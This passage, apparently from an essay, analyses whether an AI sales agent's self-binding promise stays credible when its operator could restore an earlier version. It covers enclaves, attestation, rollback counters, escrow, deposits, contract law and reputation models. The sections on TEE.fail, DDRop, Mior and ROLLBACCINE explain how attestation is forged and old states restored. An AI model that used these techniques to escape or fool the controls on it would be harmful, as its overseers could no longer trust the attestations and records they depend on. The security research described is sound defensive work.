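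Apple would also have trouble repairing such a flaw. According to Apple's *Escrow security for iCloud Keychain*, any attempt to change the modules' software makes them delete their private key, and the customers they protect lose their backups. Those customers can enroll again, so Apple can start over with a new system. A supplier that had destroyed every earlier version of its agent could not recover so easily if the bound version turned out to have a serious fault.

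The supplier would also find it harder to repeat Apple's procedure. Apple had a small number of cards with serial numbers, and from the beginning it designed the cards, bags and safes to prevent copying. It destroyed the cards before any customer relied on the system and never needed them again. The earlier version of the agent, by contrast, is an ordinary file that many machines have loaded during normal business. By the time the supplier wants to destroy it, nobody may know how many copies there are.

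### Zcash's ceremonies

Zcash, a digital currency launched in 2016, went further by involving people outside the company behind it. Zcash lets users prove that a payment is valid without revealing who paid whom or how much. The original proof system needed public values that somebody had to compute from a secret random number. Anyone who knew the secret afterwards could counterfeit coins undetected.

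So six people in different places each generated a part of the secret. They took turns using their parts to compute the public values, without putting the parts together, and then destroyed the parts. A counterfeiter would have needed all six, so the system was safe from this attack if even one participant had really destroyed theirs. A later ceremony for a new version of the system had 87 participants in its first stage.

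This greatly reduces the trust each person has to earn. Suppose an outsider thinks each participant has a 50% chance of keeping a copy. If their choices are independent, the chance that all six keep one is 0.5⁶, or about 1.6%. Even two such participants would bring the chance down to 25%, below the client's limit of 40%. The choices might not be independent, though, because the participants could know one another or use the same faulty software.

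The original ceremony also had a flaw that would have let someone counterfeit coins even if all six participants had destroyed their parts. Its published record included values that should have remained secret, and anyone who understood their significance could have used them. Ariel Gabizon, a cryptographer at the company, discovered the flaw in March 2018. The company fixed it that October and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it.

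Unlike the Zcash secret, which nobody ever had in full, the supplier's weights have already been on its machines as a complete file, so splitting them among several custodians now would achieve little.

The supplier could encrypt its next agent's weights as soon as training ends and divide the key among independent custodians. If one of them destroyed their part, nobody could decrypt the file again. But a machine needs the decrypted weights to run the agent, and whoever controls the machine could copy them then, unless an enclave prevented it. People can compute with a secret that stays divided, as the Zcash participants did, but these methods would run a large language model far more slowly than normal. Divided keys are therefore best suited to a version that goes straight into storage, but the client is worried about one that has been in use.

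### When a court forbids deletion

An operator that intends to delete something may not be allowed to. During a lawsuit by the New York Times and other publishers, a US court ordered OpenAI in May 2025 to keep records of ChatGPT's output that it would otherwise have deleted, including private conversations. Willison (2025), in *23rd October 2025*, quotes the duty to "preserve and segregate all output log data". The order covered even users who weren't involved in the case.

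OpenAI's duty to keep new data ended on 26 September 2025, according to its *How we’re responding to The New York Times’ data demands* (2025). But MLex's *OpenAI freed from US chat-preservation order in discovery deal with news outlets* (2025) reported that OpenAI would still keep the data it had already saved, except data from the European Economic Area, Switzerland and the UK. It would also continue to save the output of certain accounts.

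The order applied to logs, not weights, but a court could presumably require a company to preserve a model if the model were evidence. The supplier might promise the client on Monday to delete the earlier version, then receive such an order on Tuesday. A copy that the supplier has to store separately for a court threatens the client less than an ordinary backup, but the supplier still has it, and the client may not know that the promise wasn't kept.

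### When a regulator requires it

Regulators have also ordered companies to delete models. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) accused the photo storage company Everalbum of misleading users about its use of face recognition. The FTC's *Agreement Containing Consent Order*, made final in 2021, gave Everalbum 90 days to delete any model or algorithm it had developed with biometric information from users of its Ever app. Harvard's JOLT Digest reported that Commissioner Rohit Chopra called this an "important course correction" because earlier settlements had let Google and Facebook keep algorithms built on improperly obtained data.

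Like the client, the FTC couldn't prove that no copies were left, so it relied mainly on making it legally risky to lie. Everalbum had to confirm the deletion in a written statement sworn under penalty of perjury and submit a sworn compliance report a year later. The FTC could demand further sworn reports and records on ten days' notice, interview employees who agreed to it, and have its staff pose as customers. The order did not require an outside expert to search the company's storage.

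The FTC's order also let Everalbum keep anything that another law or a court required it to keep, but the company had to tell the FTC what it was keeping and why. Once that duty ended, Everalbum had 30 days to confirm that it had deleted the material. A client could ask the supplier for the same terms, so that it would at least learn of any copy held for a court.

The FTC may soon stop using this remedy. *US FTC could be headed away from data-deletion remedies* (Hughes and Whitford, 2026) quotes Commissioner Mark Meador as saying that such deletions "are viewed as the more extreme measures". Private parties can still use sworn statements, though a false one in a private contract may have milder legal consequences than lying to a federal agency.

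A sworn statement can change the client's decision without proving anything about the files. Suppose the client thinks that half of all suppliers would really delete every copy, and that the other half would secretly keep one and restore it. With *q* at 0.5, the client refuses to prepay. Now the client asks for a sworn statement from the engineers responsible. Every honest supplier provides one, but in half of the dishonest firms the engineers refuse to risk prosecution. Among the suppliers that provide a statement, the share of dishonest ones is

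0.25/(0.25 + 0.5) = 1/3.

This value of *q* is below the client's limit of 0.4, so prepaying is now worth about 0.7. If only one in ten of the dishonest firms failed to provide a signed statement, *q* would still be about 0.47 and the client should refuse. For *q* to fall below the limit, more than a third of the dishonest firms must be unable or unwilling to sign. A proof of secure erasure would hardly change the client's estimate, because a supplier with another copy on a spare disk can pass that test as easily as an honest one.

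## Hardware and outside custody that make an old copy useless

The supplier doesn't have to delete the earlier version of its agent if that version can no longer do harm. An old copy threatens the client because it can act in the agent's name, with the same signing key and accounts. Suppose an independent warehouse stores the machine parts and ships them only on instructions signed with a key that only the bound version can use. The supplier could then keep any number of old copies, and none could sell the client's parts to somebody else.

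This requires keeping the key where the supplier can't reach it, even though the supplier runs the agent. The alternative is to leave the money or goods with an outsider.

### Keeping a key from the owner of the machine

An enclave is a protected area of a processor whose contents the machine's owner cannot read or alter while it runs. Schneier (2025) explains in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves* that enclaves let one party run the chip, another secure it, and a third control the data. Here the supplier would run the chip, a manufacturer such as Intel or AMD would secure it, and the agent would hold the key.

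The client uses remote attestation to check which program is inside the enclave. When the enclave starts, the processor computes a fingerprint of the program and signs a report containing it with a key certified by the manufacturer. The program can add a little data to the report, such as a public key it has just generated. If the fingerprint matches that of the program the client inspected, the client knows that this program holds the corresponding private key. This addresses the cryptographers' complaint that a proof about some code doesn't show that an agent is running it.

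Large models can now run this way. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes a system that protects the weights and prompts in the main processor, in the graphics processors and on the links between them. *Conditional Recall* cites a slowdown of no more than 7% on Nvidia's previous generation of chips.

An enclave can also save data to an ordinary disk by sealing it, which means encrypting it with a key that depends on the chip and the program. A different program gets a different key, so the earlier version could not open what the bound version had saved. But Intel's older enclave system, SGX, can also let one program open data sealed by another from the same developer (Brandenburger, Lorenz and colleagues, 2017, *Rollback and Forking Detection for Trusted Execution Environments using Lightweight Collective Memory*). A supplier that is also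 the developer could use this option to pass the bound version's key to the earlier one. The client has to check that the program doesn't allow this and has no update command through which the supplier could load other weights.

### Restarting on an old disk

An enclave loses the contents of its memory when it stops, so a program that needs to keep data must save it outside the enclave in a sealed file. The supplier can't read or change that file, but can copy it today and put the copy back next month.

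*ROLLBACCINE* (Chu, Balasubramanian and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a program that allows ten guesses at a PIN and records the number of guesses on disk. An attacker makes a few guesses, crashes the enclave, restores the disk to its state before those guesses, and guesses again. The restarted program cannot distinguish this from an ordinary crash, so the attacker gets unlimited guesses.

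The supplier could do the same with an agent that had trained itself inside an enclave. The disk would hold weights that the same surrounding program had sealed before the training. If the supplier restarted the enclave with that file, the earlier version would come back, along with any key the file contained. Attestation wouldn't reveal this, because the report identifies the program that started but not the age of the data it loaded.

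Engineers use the term "state continuity" to mean that a system should only move forward from its latest state. *Chimera* (2026) notes that enclaves still don't guarantee it.

### A counter that only goes up

The usual remedy is a counter that the enclave can raise but nobody can lower.

1. After each change, the enclave raises the counter by one.
2. It stamps the new state with the counter's value and seals the two together.
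3. It writes the sealed file to the ordinary disk.
4. When it restarts, it opens whatever file the disk supplies and compares the stamp with the counter. It continues only if the numbers match.

Suppose the agent has saved three states and the counter stands at 3.

| State | Contents | Stamp | What happens on restart |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Earlier version of the agent | 1 | The enclave refuses it, because 1 is not 3 |
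| 2 | Bound version, before the client's order | 2 | The enclave refuses it, because 2 is not 3 |
| 3 | Bound version, with the client's payment on record | 3 | The enclave accepts it |

The supplier can't relabel state 1 as state 3, because any change to the stamp breaks the seal. Restarting the agent from state 2 would also be dangerous, even though that state contains the bound version, because the agent would not know that the client had paid.

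If the machine crashes after the counter reaches 4 but before state 4 is on the disk, the newest file is state 3, and the enclave treats the crash as an attack. Writing the file first avoids this, but a crash could then leave an unfinished state 4 on the disk for an attacker to use later. *It's a Feature, Not a Bug* (Burke, Vahldiek-Oberwagner and colleagues, 2025) adopts a rule from earlier work that raises the counter by two after every crash, here from 3 to 5, so a leftover state 4 can never match.

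Brandenburger and colleagues also note that hardware counters can take several milliseconds to update, which is too slow for a busy server. They add that each counter is tied to one machine, so moving a program to another machine requires help from someone trusted.

Many current enclaves have no counter. The first version of Intel's SGX had one, but the newer systems from Intel and AMD, which protect a whole virtual machine, do not, so they need a separate chip or an outside service to provide one. It matters to the client who runs that service, because a supplier that could reset the counter could restore any state it liked.

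To save time, some systems update the outside counter only after a batch of changes. In *CVM-Store* (2026), the machine's owner can still return the system to the last batch the outside service confirmed. A client dealing with such a system should therefore wait to pay until the service has confirmed the batch containing the agent's self-binding.

### Letting other machines or customers remember

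Rollbaccine, which Chu and colleagues built, keeps the record on other machines. Whenever a program needs its data to survive a crash, Rollbaccine waits until at least one other machine, also running an enclave, has received the data. A restarted machine gets the latest record from the others and uses their disks to repair its own. Programs can use Rollbaccine without modification.

Rollbaccine slowed programs by at most 19% in most tests, including those of a widely used database. The exception was a simulated mail server that constantly forces data to disk, which lost 71% of its throughput. In one recovery test, the restart took 655 seconds, copying the integrity records took 11 seconds, and checking a 600 GB disk took about 395 seconds. An agent that writes a few records per order would hardly notice the slowdown in normal operation.

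Chu and colleagues assume that the enclaves are secure, that nobody physically attacks the hardware, and that the machines don't all fail together. If one company controls and attacks all the machines, Rollbaccine still detects the old data but can't recover the new data, so the program stops. The design also relies on the user or a third party to give each restarted machine a new identity, so that nobody can run the old and new machines side by side. Here the user is the supplier, who is also the suspected attacker, so an outsider would have to assign the identities.

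Brandenburger and colleagues instead have each customer keep the number of its last request and a short fingerprint of everything the agent had done up to then. The customer sends both with its next request. If they don't match the enclave's own record, the enclave has gone back to an old state, and it halts. In tests, a simple database using this method reached 72% to 98% of its throughput in an enclave without this protection.

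A customer discovers the problem only when it next contacts the enclave, by which time the earlier version may have sold the goods. The supplier could also run two enclaves, with state 3 for the client and state 1 for a rival bidder. To expose such splits, the protocol tells each customer which of its requests a majority of customers have since acknowledged. If the supplier cuts a customer off from the majority, the majority no longer acknowledges that customer's new requests. But if the supplier cuts off only the rival bidder, only the rival gets the warning, and it has no reason to pass it on if it is getting the client's parts. Brandenburger and colleagues assume that the customers trust one another, which competing buyers may not.

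### Restores that outsiders can see

Blocking every restore would also prevent the supplier from fixing a faulty agent. Burke and colleagues therefore designed Rebound, which allows authorized restores but makes them impossible to hide. A separate program in an enclave handles every change of version. When the supplier restores state 1, Rebound creates state 4 with the same contents and a note of where they came from, instead of moving the counter back. A log records who asked for the restore and why. Rebound seals the log together with the state, so nobody can remove the entry without breaking the seal.

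Rebound can also mark a version as permanently ineligible for restoring. The supplier could then rule out the earlier version in front of the client without having to find and delete every copy, because Rebound would not restore any that remained.

In tests with ordinary software releases, a restore took about 20 seconds, including less than one second added by Rebound. Burke and colleagues didn't test Rebound on model weights. They leave others to decide who may order a restore, though they suggest requiring two of three people to approve destructive commands.

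Being able to see a restore may be enough to protect the client. In the results on unseen contracts, the supplier's promise was worthless because the client could never tell which version was in service. With a public log, a client who pays in monthly instalments can stop paying as soon as the earlier version appears. The client can also read the stated reason for the restore, and might keep paying if the supplier was fixing wrong delivery dates and the restored version still had to honor the price. A log protects a client who has already paid in full much less, because seeing the restore doesn't bring the money back, though the log does provide good evidence for a court.

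### An agent that changed its own passwords

In 2024, developers from Nous Research and Teleport, a project of the blockchain research firm Flashbots, tried to give an AI agent sole control of an X account. The agent, TEE_HEE, posted every 30 minutes. The developers wanted to prove that they weren't writing the posts, and promising to forget the password would not have proved it.

They gave the enclave the passwords to an email account and an X account. The program in the enclave then shut them out:

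1. It checked that the email account had no recovery options, generated a new password and changed the old one.
2. It logged in to X, changed that password too, and linked the X account to the email account.
3. It removed any phone number and connected apps from the X account and ended all other sessions.
4. It obtained an access token that let the agent read and post.

Immediately after the password change, the processor signed an attestation report that included the name of the X account. The code was public, so anyone could build the program, compute its fingerprint and compare it with the one in the report. The enclave also generated a cryptocurrency wallet key, which never left the enclave.

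The developers still had copies of the agent's code and could have run an older version. But that version couldn't have posted from the account, because it didn't have the password. The supplier could use the same method for the key that releases the client's parts.

In the experiment, the enclave disclosed the account's credentials to the administrator seven days after launch, so the account could be recovered or moved to a new agent. For a client, a one-week commitment would be long enough for a software license, but not for parts due in six months.

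The developers could also silence TEE_HEE by switching off the one machine it ran on, though they couldn't make it post something else.

The language model ran outside the enclave, on a service called OpenRouter, which the developers acknowledged trusting to run the model faithfully. The enclave protected the agent's memory, surrounding software and passwords, but a different model could have been writing the posts. If the supplier's agent had bound itself by altering its weights, this arrangement would have left the altered weights unprotected. Newer systems that protect graphics processors could fix this by keeping the weights inside the enclave.

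### Attacks on enclaves in 2025 and 2026

Because the supplier owns the machine, it is a more dangerous opponent than most enclaves are built to resist. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, built a device for under $1,000 that sits between a server's processor and its memory and records the encrypted traffic. From this traffic they extracted the attestation key of Intel machines that had all current security updates. Anyone with such a key can sign a report stating that a program is running in an enclave when it isn't.

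They also used the stolen key against dstack, the software framework TEE_HEE ran on, and passed off an Nvidia attestation from another computer as their own. With such a key, TEE_HEE's developers could have published a convincing report while keeping the password. The supplier could also show the client a report for the bound version while running the earlier one.

De Meulemeester, Gloor and colleagues (2026) went further in *DDRop*, using a device with $159 of parts that makes memory silently ignore selected writes, so the processor reads old data as if they were new. The counter described above doesn't prevent this, because it checks the state only on restart, and DDRop changes what the processor reads while the program is running. On Intel's system, the researchers used the device to give their own program the fingerprint of a trusted one.

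Both attacks require somebody to open the server and insert the device. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that its enclaves are not meant to resist such attacks. AMD's *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) takes the same position and says AMD plans no fix. If the supplier keeps the server in its own building, an enclave may therefore add little more than $1,000 and some skilled labor to *k*, the cost of restoring.

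The supplier can reduce this problem by running the agent in someone else's data center. Flashbots, which has an interest in enclaves being trusted, argues that the attack doesn't affect its network because every operator must use an approved cloud. A supplier in such a cloud would need an accomplice there to install the device. Chuang and colleagues report that several projects are introducing ways for users to check where a processor is. The client would then trust the cloud company's guards as well as the chip.

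Other attacks don't require a special device. XCA's *Mior* (2026) describes one on AMD's enclaves that can alter a protected machine's memory and forge its attestation. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the attacker must control the server's basic software and a plug-in device such as a graphics card, as a server's owner normally does. The researchers altered the memory in all 1,000 attempts on the one chip they tested. AMD issued a firmware fix dated 12 August and planned to send server makers another update in December.

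In *Insecure Despite Proven Updated* (2026), researchers used software alone to extract a root secret from an older generation of AMD server chips. Attestation depends on such secrets, so a client who relies on it trusts the manufacturer to have protected them.

A genuine attestation report can also mislead. SC Media's *Confidential computing’s remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) covers research led by Muhammad Usama Sardar of TU Dresden on connections that combine attestation with encryption. A client can check a legitimate enclave and still send its data to a compromised machine, because the check covers the software but doesn't identify the machine that is answering. The researchers tried seven ways of tying the report to the connection, and none prevented this.

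### Leaving the money with someone else

Escrow avoids most of these problems. The client pays a neutral third party, which passes the money to the supplier once the parts arrive and returns it if they don't. The earlier version of the agent can demand a surcharge, but it can't access the payment.

Suppose the 6 that the client stood to lose in the example was the price of the parts. With the price in escrow, a broken deal costs the client only some delay, worth perhaps 1. Paying is then worth 4(1 − *q*) − *q* = 4 − 5*q*, so the client can accept any *q* below 0.8 instead of 0.4. The supplier's 9 from breaking the deal included the client's 6, so the supplier would now get at most 3, less than the 4 it earns by delivering. Even a supplier that could restore a backup for free would prefer to deliver, unless another buyer offered much more for the parts.

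Escrow would protect the client just as well if the agent had never altered itself. The commitment now depends on the escrow company, so the agent's self-binding adds little.

The escrow company has to be honest and decide whether the parts arrived in good order. Sun, Stephenson and colleagues (2023), in *Cooperative AI via Decentralized Commitment Devices*, warn that a single trusted intermediary may collude with one side, even with a long-term reputation at stake. They recommend studying smart contracts, programs that the computers in a blockchain network run jointly. A smart contract could hold the client's payment so that no single company could take the money or change the rules. It could release the payment when a courier's signed confirmation arrives and refund it if none arrives within seven months.

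But smart contracts have intermediaries too. The people who run the computers that order transactions can see pending transactions and insert their own first, at others' expense. A contract also relies on somebody to report outside events, so if the courier wrongly confirms the delivery, the contract pays the supplier.

A smart contract could in principle enforce the bound version's decisions directly by requiring proof that a particular neural network had approved an action. But in 2023 Sun and colleagues reported that such proofs made models run 10 to 20 times slower, even for a model the size of GPT-2, which is tiny by current standards. Most systems instead assume that an action is valid unless someone challenges it, and Sun and colleagues warn that this works badly when a single violation could be extremely profitable.

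### The DAO theft

Even a smart contract is final only as long as the network's participants keep applying its rules. The DAO was an investment fund that existed as a set of smart contracts on the Ethereum blockchain. In the spring of 2016 it raised about $150 million in ether, Ethereum's currency. Under its terms, the code took precedence over any description of it.

On 17 June 2016, somebody exploited a mistake in that code. When an investor withdrew money, the contract paid out before it updated the investor's balance, so a program could withdraw the same money repeatedly. The thief moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth roughly $50 million, into a subsidiary fund. The DAO's rules prevented anyone from withdrawing from that fund for several weeks.

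Ethereum's developers and users spent those weeks arguing about whether to intervene. Opponents said a contract's outcome should stand even when people dislike it, because that was the reason to use a blockchain. Supporters thought letting the thief keep such a large share of all ether would do more damage. On 20 July, most of the network switched to new software that moved the DAO's ether into a contract from which investors could reclaim it. The change didn't rewind the whole ledger, so other people's transactions remained. A minority rejected it and continued the original ledger, which still exists as Ethereum Classic.

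The people who run a blockchain can therefore act together as an operator and reverse an outcome that the code made final. But this reversal was public, took more than a month, and needed the agreement of thousands of people with a lot of money at stake. Nobody would organize anything similar over an order of machine parts, so the risk to the client is negligible.

The client has more reason to worry about the original mistake, which was that The DAO's code did something its programmers never intended. A contract for machine parts could do the same. A fixed price or a deadline is easy to write as code. A promise to deliver parts "of good quality", or to be reasonable if a storm closes the port, is much harder, and the supplier may have wanted an AI agent because it can handle such cases. The more the parties leave to the agent's judgment, the more the client again depends on which version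 of the agent is judging.

### Switching the agent off

None of these arrangements can force the supplier to keep the agent running. Chu and colleagues accept that whoever controls the machine can always stop the program, and TEE_HEE's developers only had to turn off its machine to stop it.

Whether switching the agent off breaks its promise depends on what it promised. If it promised not to do something, such as spend a deposit or reveal a secret, switching it off keeps the promise, provided that nobody else has the key. But if it promised to deliver something, switching it off breaks the promise, just as restoring it from a backup would. In the independent warehouse example, the parts would stay on the shelf because nobody else could sign for them. The supplier couldn't sell them to a higher bidder, but it could threaten to leave the agent off until the client paid more.

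An automatic deadline weakens this threat. The warehouse could agree to ship the parts to the client if it hears nothing from the agent for six months. The supplier would then gain nothing by switching the agent off, but the client would have to trust the warehouse to follow its instructions.

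## What would stop an operator from restoring

The client can ask whether the supplier would want to restore, rather than trying to take away its power to do so. The argument's fifth premise is that the operator may gain by restoring, and the two sides can change how much it would gain.

Suppose the restore cost *k* is 1. The supplier then gets 4 by delivering and 9 − 1 = 8 by restoring an earlier version and breaking the deal, so its temptation is 4. A forfeited deposit, a court award or lost business could remove this temptation if it cost the supplier at least 4 and applied only when the supplier broke the deal.

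### Deposits

Suppose the supplier leaves a deposit *D* with a third party and forfeits it if it breaks the deal. Restoring is then worth 8 − *D*, which is no better than delivering if *D* is at least 4. A client who doesn't know *k* should ask for a deposit of 5, which is enough even if restoring costs nothing.

Economists call such a deposit a hostage (Williamson 1983, *Credible Commitments*). *Commitments by Hostage Posting* (Raub 2009) analyzes a game with the same structure as the client's problem and finds that a selfish party will offer a hostage voluntarily, because otherwise it gets no deal. The hostage needn't be money. For example, an employer may hesitate to train a new employee who could then leave for a better offer. The employee can ease that worry by buying a house near the office, which makes leaving more expensive.

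A deposit also has an advantage over the supplier's training bill, because an honest supplier gets its deposit back but would have to pay the training bill just as a dishonest one would.

Raub distinguishes a hostage's effect on the party that posts it from the compensation it gives the other side. If the client receives the forfeited 4, it loses 2 instead of 6 when the deal is broken. Prepaying is then worth 4(1 − *q*) − 2*q* = 4 − 6*q*, so the client can accept up to a two-thirds probability of restoring. According to Raub, experiments show that compensation has a strong effect on trust.

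But a client who stands to receive the deposit has a reason to allege a breach that never happened. One solution is a hostage that only the promisor values. In the "Ugly princess" example in Parisi (2017), a king who loves two daughters equally should hand over the plainer one, because her captor will be less tempted to keep her. A hostage like this doesn't compensate the client, though, so a cash deposit with a neutral holder is usually more practical.

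Accidents limit how large a deposit can be. Suppose an honest supplier has a 10% chance of losing its deposit because a storm delays the parts, but still earns its 4. Delivering is now worth 4 − 0.1*D*, and restoring is worth 8 − *D*. The deposit must be at least 4.44 to remove the temptation to restore, and an honest supplier will refuse to post more than 40. If accidents were more than 50% likely, no deposit would satisfy both conditions.

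The holder must also be willing to keep the deposit after a breach, and the supplier must mind losing it. Friedman's *The Hostage Problem* describes how John Marshal gave King Stephen of England his son William to guarantee a surrender. John broke the agreement and, when Stephen threatened to kill the boy, replied that he could make more sons. Stephen had overestimated how much John valued the hostage, and he couldn't bring himself to kill William. Cash in a third party's account avoids both problems.

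### Would a court hold the supplier to the promise?

The client may not need a deposit if it can sue. A court would have to award 10 to leave the client as well off as if the supplier had delivered, because the client lost 6 and missed an expected gain of 4. Ignoring legal fees, the supplier's expected penalty reaches 4 if the client has a 40% chance of winning and collecting the full amount. On a small order, though, the fees could easily exceed the award, and the supplier would know that the client wouldn't sue.

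The client also has to know whom to sue. Chan and colleagues propose linking agents to the legal identity of a person or company, partly because this would provide evidence that an agent made a contract on somebody's behalf.

The lack of a human signature is unlikely to be a problem. Under Ohio's version of a widely adopted American statute, which Trellis reproduces, electronic agents can form a contract even if no individual reviewed what they did. The Model Law on Automated Contracting, adopted in 2024 by UNCITRAL, the United Nations commission on trade law, takes a similar approach. Unless the parties have agreed otherwise, it treats an automated system's action as the action of whoever uses the system for that purpose, even if the outcome was unexpected. The Model Law has force only in countries that enact it.

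This rule covers both the making and the performance of a contract, so it would apply to both versions of the supplier's agent. The bound version's promise and the earlier version's demand for a surcharge would both count as the supplier's own, so the supplier couldn't excuse itself by saying that a different model had made the promise.

An optional article bars the other party from relying on an agent's action if the operator could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew or should have known that. A client who tricked the agent into selling machine parts for a dollar would probably lose, but one who agreed to an ordinary fixed price should be able to rely on it.

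Court decisions so far mostly favor the client, although none of the best-known involves an agent like the supplier's. Air Canada's chatbot promised a customer a discount that the airline later refused to give. The airline argued that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission", according to PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies*. The tribunal awarded the customer 812.02 Canadian dollars because Air Canada had misled him, which is not quite the same as enforcing a contract. Schneier on Security's *If an AI Chatbot Misleads You, Who Is to Blame?* (2026) argues that the law should treat AI agents as agents of whoever deploys them, just as it treats a company's human agents.

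DLA Piper's *The emerging common law of chatbots* (2026) describes a similar decision by the Higher Regional Court of Hamm in Germany. The court held two doctors who performed beauty treatments responsible for a chatbot's false statements that they were specialists, but it allowed an appeal. California has also barred defendants from arguing that an AI system caused harm autonomously, though they can still dispute whether the harm was foreseeable.

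China's Hangzhou Internet Court reached the opposite result in December 2025. A general-purpose chatbot told a user surnamed Liang that he would receive 100,000 yuan if its information about a university was wrong. The information was wrong, and Liang sued for 9,999 yuan. The court ruled that the promise did not bind the company because an AI has no legal status and can't express a binding intention of its own, the chatbot was not acting as the company's agent or messenger, and Liang could not reasonably rely on what it said (CTILS, *Chinese AI Service Provider Found Not Liable for Generating AI “Hallucinations”*, 2026). Sixth Tone adds that the developer had not authorized the system to speak for the company.

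The supplier's case differs on the last two points, because the supplier put its agent in charge of sales and invited clients to deal with it. A court could treat the agent's messages as the supplier's own without giving the AI any legal status. Still, Patel notes that American law has not settled which terms govern a deal made by an AI agent, what counts as acceptance, or how the agent's discretion affects consent.

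The client can avoid much of this uncertainty by having a person at the supplier sign the contract. Besides promising the parts at the agreed price, the contract should forbid the supplier to let another version handle the order without notice. An unannounced restore is then itself a breach, and the client may be able to act before the delivery date. Goryachev (2026), in *Who Pays When Your AI Agent Signs the Wrong Check?*, reports that large buyers already ask vendors for advance notice of model changes, but that standard vendor contracts cap damages at 12 months of fees. A low cap could leave the supplier's penalty below 4.

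*How to Count AIs* proposes a new kind of company, the "A-corp", that humans would own and AI agents would run. It could hold property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, so an agent could put up its company's money as a deposit. The client would still need to know who could replace the agents running the company.

### Repeat business

A supplier that expects more orders may keep its promises even without a deposit or a court to enforce them. Suppose the client places the same order every month as long as it trusts the supplier. Let *δ*, the discount factor, be what a profit of 1 next month is worth to the supplier today. It is below 1 because money now is worth more than money later, and because the client might stop buying for reasons other than a breach. Let *d* be the chance that the client notices a breach and ends the relationship.

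Breaking one deal gains the supplier 4 immediately. With probability *d*, it then loses 4 a month from next month onwards, which is worth 4*δ*/(1 − *δ*) today. The supplier keeps its promise if the expected loss is at least as large as the gain:

*d* × 4*δ*/(1 − *δ*) ≥ 4, or *δ* ≥ 1/(1 + *d*).

*δ* must be at least 0.5 if the client always notices a breach, and at least 0.8 if it notices only one in four. A client can easily miss a breach when the supplier has a plausible excuse, such as a steel shortage that supposedly forced it to raise the price. Interest rates matter little over a month, but a client that is only 70% likely to order again gives the supplier a *δ* of at most 0.7, which is below the 0.8 required when *d* is 0.25.

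*Hope, Signals, and Silicon* (2025) applies the same principle to professors who promise research assistants a strong reference letter in return for poorly paid work. Nobody can enforce the promise in court, so it holds only as long as the future relationship is worth more to the professor than what they would gain by breaking it.

The supplier has more to lose if other clients hear about the breach. *Turning the Ratchet* (2024) models an employer whose workers can all see when it breaks a promise to one of them, and can all punish it. Medieval merchants needed an organization to do this. adambrown.info summarizes a theory by the economists Greif, Milgrom and Weingast that rulers encouraged merchant guilds because organized merchants made the rulers' promises of protection credible. Trade grew after the guilds formed, which is evidence against a rival theory that they were cartels, because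 cartels should have reduced trade. The supplier's clients would similarly need a way to share complaints, and the supplier must not be able to escape those complaints by trading under a new name.

One very large order can still break the arrangement. Suppose *δ* is 0.8 and the client always notices a breach, so the supplier's future profits are worth 16. If the client places an order *s* times the usual size, all the payoffs grow in proportion except the cost of restoring, which stays at 1, so the temptation is 5*s* − 1. This exceeds 16 once the order is more than 3.4 times the usual size. Raub calls such a case a "golden opportunity". For an order ten times the usual size, the temptation is 49, and the client should ask for a deposit of at least 33 to cover the difference.

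An order that both sides know is the last has the same problem, because the supplier has no future sales to lose. The client won't prepay for it, so the supplier has nothing to lose by breaking the deal on the previous order, and this reasoning extends back to the first order. Reputation works best when neither side knows when the relationship will end.

### When the client can't see what the supplier would lose

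These calculations assume that the client knows the supplier's temptation. Li (2026), in *Hidden Commitment Power is Powerless*, considers the case where only the party making the promise knows its own temptation. Li uses "commitment power" to mean the largest temptation a party can resist and still keep its promise, which depends on what the party would lose by breaking it.

In Li's main example, a company borrows from an investor and offers an interest rate *r*. The investor chooses an amount *i* to lend, which costs the investor *i* + *i*²/2 and earns the company 2*i*. The company owes *i* + *ri*. If it doesn't pay, a court takes its assets, which Li calls its endowment, and gives them to the investor.

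Suppose first that everyone can see the company's endowment. An investor who expects repayment earns *ri* − *i*²/2, which is highest when *i* equals *r*. The company then keeps *r* − *r*², which is highest at a rate of 0.5, where its payoff is 0.25. At that rate it owes 0.75, so its promise is credible only if its endowment is at least 0.75. A company with an endowment of 0.24 can credibly offer a rate of at most 0.2, at which it owes 0.2 + 0.04 = 0.24 and its payoff is 0.16.

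If the endowments are hidden, a weak company (with 0.24) can copy the offer of a strong one (with 0.75). If an investor believed the offer, they would invest 0.5. The weak company would gain 1 from the investment and lose 0.24 in court, leaving it with 0.76 instead of the 0.16 it could earn honestly. Investors therefore can't simply trust an offer of 0.5.

Perhaps investors could accept some defaults and lend to every company on average terms. If 90% of companies are strong and every company offers 0.5, the investor's best choice is to invest 0.35. A strong company then repays and keeps 0.175, while a weak one defaults and gets 0.46, both more than 0.16.

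Li shows why this arrangement is unstable. If a strong company offers 0.34 and the investor believes it will repay, the investor puts in 0.34 and the company keeps about 0.22, which is more than 0.175. A weak company that made the same offer would get at most 0.44, less than the 0.46 it gets now. An investor who sees the unexpected offer should therefore conclude that it comes from a strong company, so strong companies will make it. But they can't keep the lower rate to themselves, because a weak company would rather copy them than reveal its weakness by keeping its old offer.

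In the only stable outcome, every company offers 0.2 and earns 0.16, whatever its endowment. The share of strong companies doesn't matter, as long as investors can't rule out a weak one. Li proves that this holds well beyond the loan example. Every type of promisor does only as well as the least trustworthy type would if everyone knew what it was.

The result depends on several assumptions. The parties deal once, and the promisor can't prove its type beforehand. Types differ only in what they lose by breaking their word. The promisor always wants the other side to do more, such as invest more, but is more tempted to cheat when the other side does so. Stronger incentives for the other side cost the promisor more to honor, and a promisor who breaks the contract no longer owes what it promised. Li also assumes that people interpret surprising offers in the way just described, a rule that game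 theorists call the Intuitive Criterion. Without that rule, many other outcomes are possible, including some in which strong types do better.

The supplier's situation fits this model only roughly, because the client either prepays or doesn't, whereas Li's investor chooses an amount. But if the supplier can vary its price and terms, the result is a reason not to rely on the average operator. A supplier whose restoring process is expensive gains nothing from that expense if clients can't see it and others in the market can restore for free. In one extension of Li's model where the other side can walk away, all trade stops if the worst type's terms are not worth accepting.

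Li concludes that disclosure helps only if it improves the worst case. A certificate that excluded every supplier with a *k* below 5 would help, but a report that most suppliers have secure backups would not. If a credit agency put companies into bands, each would borrow on terms set for the weakest company in its band. A visible deposit also solves the problem, because the client can see what the supplier would lose.

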